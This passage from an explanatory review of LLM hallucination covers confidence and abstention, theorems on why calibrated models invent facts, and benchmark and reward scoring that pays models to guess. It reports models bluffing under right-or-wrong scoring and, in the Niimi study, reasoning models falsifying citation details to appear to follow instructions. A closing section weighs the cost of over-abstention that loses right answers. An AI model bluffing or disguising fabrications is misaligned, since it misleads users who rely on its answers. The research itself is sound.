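Qwen's refusals also had little to do with how much it knew. All 147 were on questions about events after its training text ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, though it got two-thirds of them wrong.

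Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested more directly whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added an option to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. The probability GPT-4o had given its original answer predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. After the researchers corrected for calibration, raising that probability by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points.

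However, 69.1% of the answers GPT-4o still gave were right, so withholding more than half of its answers raised its accuracy by only about five points. Its probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones so well that answering only when its probabilities were highest should have raised accuracy much more. GPT-4o therefore seems to have used only part of the information it had. The instructions may have contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

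To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. About two-thirds of this effect came from probability shifting between abstaining and the real options, and most of the rest came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given probability. But the researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where the best option scored far above abstention with cases where it scored only slightly above. The direction may therefore encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

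Together with the results for Claude and Gemma-4, this is good evidence that changing an internal signal can change whether some models answer, but weaker evidence about how much the signal matters when nobody interferes with it. Brzezinka notes that showing this would require, for example, steering the model only while it reads the question, using names that were not used to find the direction. The objection still holds for models that almost never abstain. As Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a system may detect uncertainty and still give an answer it should have checked or withheld.

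Kazei's steering results also suggest that the decision to answer is partly separate from the stored facts. Steering Qwen away from refusal turned most of its refusals into false answers but left its correct answers intact. Steering it towards refusal made most false answers begin like a refusal, though only about a third ended as one. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its internal numbers, worked as well as steering. In this small model, the steering direction seems to control how the reply begins, not what the model knows.

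### How sure a model says it is

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a user asks Gemma 3 27B for a confidence rating, the model retrieves a signal that formed earlier, at the line break just after its answer, rather than simply reporting the answer's probability. When the researchers replaced the internal numbers at that line break with those from a question the model was unsure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

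Answer probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal numbers at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence is therefore a partly separate judgment, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than the probabilities did (71% of the time, compared with 75%).

In smaller models, the internal signal of accuracy can be almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares the direction in a model's activations that predicts how often it answers a question correctly with the direction that predicts its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between them stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Reading the accuracy signal and steering the stated confidence to match it cut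 calibration error by a factor of four to seven across the models tested, so the models had useful information about their accuracy that their stated confidence left out.

Post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights tend to sound sure whether or not they are right. When asked only to state their confidence as a percentage, they give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated ratings to a small group of components in two models with 3 billion weights. Steering these components lowered one model's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11. Part of such a gain can come from lowering every rating, which reduces the error of a model that is usually wrong even if its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

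Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
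| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. Larger models within a family did better than smaller ones, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The models also had to give a number every time, so the test doesn't measure how certain they sound in ordinary conversation, where users rarely ask for one.

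Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on questions that no model could answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about exact words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. In the book questions, as in the one about Karpathy's papers, the subject is famous but the model may lack the detail.

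## Why training on true text still yields false statements

Models learn some false answers from false training text, such as documents that repeat a common myth. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model trained only on true text will still write false statements if it is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. They also prove a minimum error rate for facts such as birthdays. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature*, where Corollary 1 and Theorem 2 below are Theorems 1 and 3.

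The result needs a proof because some programs trained on true text never make errors. Examples are a program that answers "I don't know" to everything and one that copies out a random training document. Both fail at the task of pretraining, which is to estimate how probable any text is, including text outside the training set. A model that estimated these probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text.

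### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, each appearing as often as it does in the training language, and half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible ones. A base model can take this test without further training. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Corollary 1 links the model's score on this test to what it writes:

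err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts that it labels valid and how often those texts occur in the training language.

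The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to mislabel an item. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model labels an error valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test.

Now suppose the model labels some valid texts as errors because it gives each of them a low probability. If these texts make up 30% of the training language, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also write low-probability texts 30% of the time. Few of those can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each low-probability text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So the model must write errors nearly 30% of the time, again about twice the share of the test that it mislabels this way.

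The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a birthday missing from the training data. A model that has never seen the date might give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%, and δ is zero because the model labels nothing valid. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

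If the model always answered "I don't know" while the training text always gave a date, δ would be 1 and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. The argument depends on δ being small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training language, but the model writes them only 60% of the time. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's pretraining score, so training should remove the gap if the model can make that simple adjustment. A small δ is only a weak kind of calibration, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing.

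Corollary 1 covers any reason a model might misjudge texts. Spelling follows patterns that models learn well, so it causes few errors. Other errors arise because the model's design doesn't suit the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. Since one sentence should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time across the two, however much text it has seen. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern.

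### Facts that follow no pattern

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already given a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but their analysis did not include questions or the option to abstain. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that their work distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, while the sum of 17 and 38 is systematic.

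The 2025 proof makes this precise. Every question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Each training example pairs a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is then

sr = questions answered exactly once in the training data ÷ N

where N is the total number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays, four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three other people. The singleton rate is 3/10, or 30%, although three of the five people (60%) appear only once. Kalai and colleagues' summary that "20% of birthday facts" appear once is therefore easy to misread, because the rate is a share of statements and not of people.

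The singleton rate matters because Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. In the example, this gives a 30% chance that the next statement concerns a new person, though ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate.

If a question's answer never appeared in training, the trained model would be the same whatever the right answer was. One can therefore imagine drawing the answer at random after training has finished. The model's labels can't depend on that draw, so on average it mislabels half the test items for such questions. Doubling that half, as in Corollary 1, gives the whole share of unanswered questions, which the singleton rate estimates. Theorem 2 adds the corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

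err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 reflects the two valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and a million training examples, the bound is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 1,000,000)/1,000 − δ ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118 − δ ≈ 0.077 − δ

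The theorem thus guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7%, or about 18% with a hundred million examples, minus the miscalibration term in each case. The table also gives an upper limit from the second half of the theorem, which describes a simple calibrated learner that memorizes every answer it sees. For other questions, the learner abstains at the rate found in the training language and otherwise picks an answer at random.

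| Training examples | Sampling deduction, in percentage points | Guaranteed minimum error, before subtracting δ | Maximum error of the simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The guaranteed minimum rises with N, but this doesn't mean that more text causes more errors. At a million examples, the simple learner's error rate is within about 1.3 percentage points of 20%, so the much lower guarantee is a loose bound. Much of the looseness comes from a simplification in the proof. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* first derives two deductions totaling 3.9 percentage points at a million examples, then replaces them with a single term that is simpler but larger. Without this simplification, the guarantee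 would be about 15.5%.

The claim that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors is therefore an approximation for very large samples. At that rate, the theorem does not guarantee any errors when there are fewer than about 330,000 examples. A narrow class of facts, such as dissertation titles in one field, might never have that many examples.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text only partly prevents false statements. Suppose 30% of the statements about obscure people's birthdays say that the date is unknown. A calibrated model could reproduce that rate by abstaining on 30% of the birthdays it has never seen and inventing dates for nearly all the others. Pretraining teaches the model how often documents express ignorance, which need not match how often the model lacks the answer.

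### How realistic the premises are

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, which makes their result stronger because they expect false text to add further errors. Weisser, in *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, objects that they give too little attention to the quality and origin of training data and leave out the people who rate models' answers. This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers an ideal case before any such rating. But the objection is fair if the theorem is treated as a full account of why real models hallucinate, because it doesn't measure how many of their errors come from bad data.

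*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 framework has no independent notion of truth. The framework defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version requires all the training text to be valid, but allows other texts to be valid too.

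Theorem 2 also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. This is reasonable for a birthday in a fixed format, but most facts can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect this variety to cause more errors, which fits the evidence that models often recall a fact in one phrasing and not another. Varied wording also makes the singleton rate hard to measure. If a fact appeared twice in different wordings, a program that treated them as different facts would count two singletons instead of none.

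The least realistic assumption is that facts follow no pattern. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a scientist's field suggests the words in a dissertation title. If such clues let a model answer half the unseen questions correctly, its error rate in the birthday example would be closer to 10% than 20%. Corollary 1 would still hold, because better guesses also mean fewer mislabelled items, but Theorem 2 would no longer apply. Theorem 2 is also uninformative for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer, because the correction 2/min|E_c| then equals 2, more than any possible error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain.

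The argument also assumes that people's questions cover the same topics, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. There could also be fewer errors, since people who asked mainly about celebrities would ask about fewer facts that are missing from the training text.

The singleton rate fits some familiar cases well. The *Nature* version notes that models rarely get country capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in training text. An obituary, however, may be the only document that gives someone's date of death. The singleton rate fits less well with another case the same version discusses, in which models often invent references to books and articles. Publications usually appear in many places, including authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should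 be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the missing facts described by Theorem 2 explain only some hallucinations, and others concern facts that the training text repeated. The finding that strong models store many facts they can't reliably recall supports this.

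The theory also counts all the falsehoods in a long answer as one error, so a biography with one wrong date is as bad by this measure as one that is entirely invented.

### An experimental test

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the database counted as a hallucination.

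As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise need not contradict the theory, because miscalibration also rose, and the theory's bound subtracts miscalibration. However, a sample of fixed size with more repetition contains fewer different films, which would give a bigram model fewer chances to join the start of one record to the end of another. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model's simple design.

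The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families. The training data came from 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

Miao and Kearns then tested the role of calibration by making it worse. They trained the smaller T5 model on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. Miscalibration rose, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They suggest that the repetition shifted probability towards facts the model had learned well, so the model wrote fewer doubtful ones. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

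Miao and Kearns's study is good evidence that rare facts and calibration both affect how often small models hallucinate. It doesn't confirm the exact bound, which they used as a guide because the size of each effect varied between models. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and the language models learned the invented biographies in fine-tuning, whereas the theorem is about pretraining. The journal version, published in February 2026, lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so their theory still needs a more independent test.

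### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A different proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), seems to show that no model can avoid hallucination, whatever its training. The proof concerns an imagined world in which every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function that a computer could calculate. In the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if it fails to match that function on at least one question, however much training it receives.

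The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers every model, at every stage of training, and every possible question, starting from 0. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's output, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the outputs of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

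This proof covers far more systems than the theorem about base models, but it gives no error rate. A model that failed on one question in a trillion would still fail infinitely often on an endless list of questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors can be made very rare even though they can't be eliminated. The proof also relies on correct answers constructed specifically to make the models fail. It doesn't show that questions people actually ask, such as when someone was born, have answers of this kind.

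Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could combine a calculator with a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and say "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

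Two months after the reply, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) again used diagonalization to argue that every model must hallucinate on some questions. The disagreement depends largely on whether abstention counts as failure. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as wrong unless it happens to be the one correct output. Similarly, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly treats silence or refusal as failure in its example of a model asked to write a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of writing.

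If a hallucination is a plausible false statement, however, "I don't know" is not one, and Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can always avoid hallucinating by saying it. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which limits how useful a model can be. The database and calculator have a perfect record, but they can answer very little. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work that found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

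The theorem of Kalai and colleagues makes errors unavoidable only for calibrated models, and so mainly for base models. Post-training can change how often a model abstains without keeping the calibration error δ small. Vempala, who developed the theory with Kalai, said when presenting the work in December 2025 that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The *Nature* version adds that a model that never hallucinates should be poorly calibrated. Poorly calibrated here means only that the model's answers no longer follow the frequencies of the training text. Such a model could decline to guess a birthday and still report accurately, if asked, that any guess would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

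## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, yet assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test and reward models. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, and many of the rewards they use in post-training follow the same rule.

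### Why a guess never scores worse

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

1. Abstaining scores 0.
2. A guess scores either 1 or 0, so it never scores worse than abstaining.
3. If the model thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
4. The question has a right answer, so the model must give at least one candidate a probability above zero. Its best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

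Even a very poor guess raises the expected score under this rule. A model that picks random dates for 1,000 birthdays it has never seen can expect about 2.7 more points than a model that abstains on all of them, but it also makes about 997 false statements. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing earns about 250 points. The argument also applies to models that can search the web, because a search sometimes fails to find the answer.

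Right-or-wrong scoring also rewards unjustified precision. Kalai and colleagues compare a bluff such as "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer would be true of Adam Kalai's birthday, but a test that asks for a day and month would give it no credit.

### How common this scoring is

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining:

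- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which ask difficult academic questions
- MATH and Omni-MATH, which test mathematics
- BBH and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to software

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, but the rating instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations. Language models also grade some of the other tests and may occasionally mark a wrong answer correct.

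Ten tests are a small sample, and most of these measure reasoning or coding more than recall of facts. The 2025 paper also includes no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares how often it guesses. Its argument from incentives gives a good reason to expect guessing, but no estimate of how much guessing the tests cause.

Some scoring has since changed. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to penalize wrong guesses because they, too, think most tests reinforce overconfidence. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave that test 15% of the weight in its nine-test Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". Much of the rest of the index still rewards only success. In its test of scientific work, for example, a model passes a task only if its work passes every check.

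If "non-hallucination" means 100% minus the hallucination rate, its 5% weight can make a model's index score fall when the model answers one more question correctly. On Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and answers 12 of the other 21 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Accuracy and non-hallucination together add 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 43, or about 10.04 points, to its index score. If it correctly answered one more question on which it had abstained, its hallucination rate would rise to 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and the total would fall to 10.00.

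A weaker model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would gain from answering another question if it were more than about 59% sure. The confidence a model needs to gain from answering therefore depends on its other results, and it can't work out that threshold from the question alone.

### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the threshold. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

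p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, an answer with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and one with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

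A hypothetical model has an answer to each of 100 questions and accurately judges how likely each answer is to be correct. It is 95% sure of 40 answers, 80% sure of 30 and 30% sure of the other 30. The table shows what it should do at different thresholds, and what it would score if it answered every question anyway.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Score if it answered everything |
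|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62 | 8 | 30 | 54 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 62 | 8 | 30 | 38 | −16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 20 | −190 |

A threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5.

The imaginary model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration: it answers if its confidence exceeds the threshold t and abstains otherwise. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, and the tester doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to word the same answer.

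Several Indian entrance exams, earlier versions of the American SAT, and earlier hallucination tests have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want two changes. The first is to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, the size of the penalty determines whether models that guess more or less often score best, and developers have no agreed target. The second is to add these thresholds to the main tests, such as SWE-bench, because a good result on a specialized hallucination test matters little if most other tests reward guessing.

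A penalty for wrong answers can't by itself make a model's confidence accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. But unlike right-or-wrong scoring, the penalty gives the model's developer a reason to correct the overconfidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule penalizes all errors equally, so a date that is off by a year receives the same penalty as an invented medical dose. They would prefer to penalize each error according to the harm it does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

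### Rewards that treat abstaining as failure

Rewards in post-training change a model's weights directly, while test scores influence a model only through its developers' choices. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses to the same question and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

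Suppose a model that doesn't know a fact writes eight responses. One is a correct guess, five are wrong guesses and two are "I don't know". The table compares two ways of rewarding them.

| Response | Reward if abstaining counts as wrong | Difference from the average | Reward if abstaining earns 0 | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one) | +1 | +1.75 | +1 | +1.5 |
| "I don't know" (two) | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
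| Wrong (five) | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

When abstaining counts as wrong, training makes the lucky guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If all six guesses had been wrong, every response would have received the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question. When abstaining earns 0, training makes "I don't know" more likely whether one guess is right or none are. It also reinforces the lucky guess, but such guesses are rare over many questions.

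Even some methods meant to reduce hallucination give abstaining no more reward than a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make reasoning traces more factual. It splits each trace into separate factual claims and checks them against Wikipedia. A right final answer earns 2 points. A wrong answer or a refusal earns −1, plus up to 1 point for supported claims in the trace. A separate reward covers the format.

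They tested the method on two models with 7 billion weights, and measured SimpleQA accuracy only on the questions each model answered. Accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56% for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but fell from 5.19% to 4.58% for Skywork-OR1, which had already learned to reason through rewards. More than 95% of both models' SimpleQA answers were therefore still wrong. Both models gained about three points on a Chinese version of the test.

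Much of the first model's improvement came from an earlier step, in which the researchers trained it on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. With that step and a reward for format alone, it scored 3.73%. Its best score, 6.16%, came when the researchers rewarded supported claims and format but not right answers. This fits the scoring argument, because that version had no reward for a lucky guess. But the evidence is weak, because removing the reward for right answers raised the score by less than two points, and made almost no difference without the worked examples.

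Still, a developer can release a reasoning model that often declines to answer, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Whether reasoning makes guessing worse

Developers train many models to reason by rewarding correct answers to math and coding problems. If "I don't know" earns no reward there, the training could make models less likely to abstain on other questions. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer or omit necessary information. They found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in math and science. An unanswerable question differs from one whose answer the model hasn't stored, so this figure doesn't directly measure guessing about obscure facts.

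Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, asked Qwen3 models TriviaQA questions with reasoning on and off:

| Number of weights | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% |
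| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Reasoning helped more often than it hurt at every model size, which agrees with the evidence that a reasoning trace can aid recall. In one of the harmful cases, a model without reasoning correctly answered "Australia" when asked which country administers Christmas Island. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". The traces in such cases often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", but the model still gave a wrong answer. Chance explains some of the changes in both directions, because the models pick tokens at random and two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions.

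Wang and colleagues then trained two of the models on groups of eight responses, six with a reasoning trace and two without. If the direct answers are right and a trace leads to a wrong one, the response with the trace scores below the group's average, and training makes it less likely. For the model with 8 billion weights, average accuracy on six factual tests rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reward training on the same questions reached only 27.9%. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 4.6% to 9.0%. The method worked well only when the researchers chose training questions on which responses with and without a trace clearly differed.

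These gains came from more right answers. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so training did not encourage the model to abstain on the 70% of questions it still failed to answer correctly.

In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) studied what happens when a model is not allowed to abstain. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, which is hard because computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. The prompt told the models to fill in every field of each reference and add no explanation. The table shows how many of the 250 references had each problem.

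| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper, with details changed to look like a journal article | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Invented paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| None of these problems | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly broke the rule about journals by citing conference papers. With reasoning, they followed the rule more often but falsified more references. For example, one response attributed a real conference paper on the forecasting method Autoformer to a journal and made up a volume and page numbers. Such an error is hard to notice because a search for the title finds a real paper.

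Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations of the instructions with distortions that are harder to detect. The last row, calculated from the study's other figures, is more favourable to reasoning, which also produced many more references with none of the three problems. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini. The study therefore shows that reasoning can produce more convincing falsehoods when the prompt doesn't let the model abstain. It doesn't show how often the same models would have abstained if given the option, which Niimi recommends that developers provide.

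### How the newest models answer without sources

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to their accuracy.

Since then accuracy has risen sharply, but models have not abstained more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. It got 67.2% right, slightly more than Fable 5's 65.4%. But it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%.

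The next table converts published rates into results per 100 questions. The last two columns apply the penalties for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 to the same answers, using unrounded figures where available.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | −109 |
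| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on accuracy, the same when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and lower when the penalty is 3 points. The test instructions said that abstaining was better than answering wrongly, but did not give the size of the penalty. The models might have abstained more often if the instructions had set a confidence threshold of 0.75 for answering.

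Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 and left about the same share of questions unanswered or partly answered, so most of its improvement came from getting more questions right. Models scored an average of two points lower on the revised set, so easier questions can't explain the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

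Other models abstain far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B on the original questions.

Some leading models also still do worse on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE, but Opus got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra 50%. Better recall would help with the knowledge questions, but when a model can't recall an answer, it must still either guess or abstain.

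### The cost of too much caution

A model that abstains more may also refuse questions it could have answered. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions and the option to abstain, it avoided about 229 wrong answers but lost about 337 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Abstaining can prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini but 49 fewer wrong ones, though abstention may not account for the whole difference.

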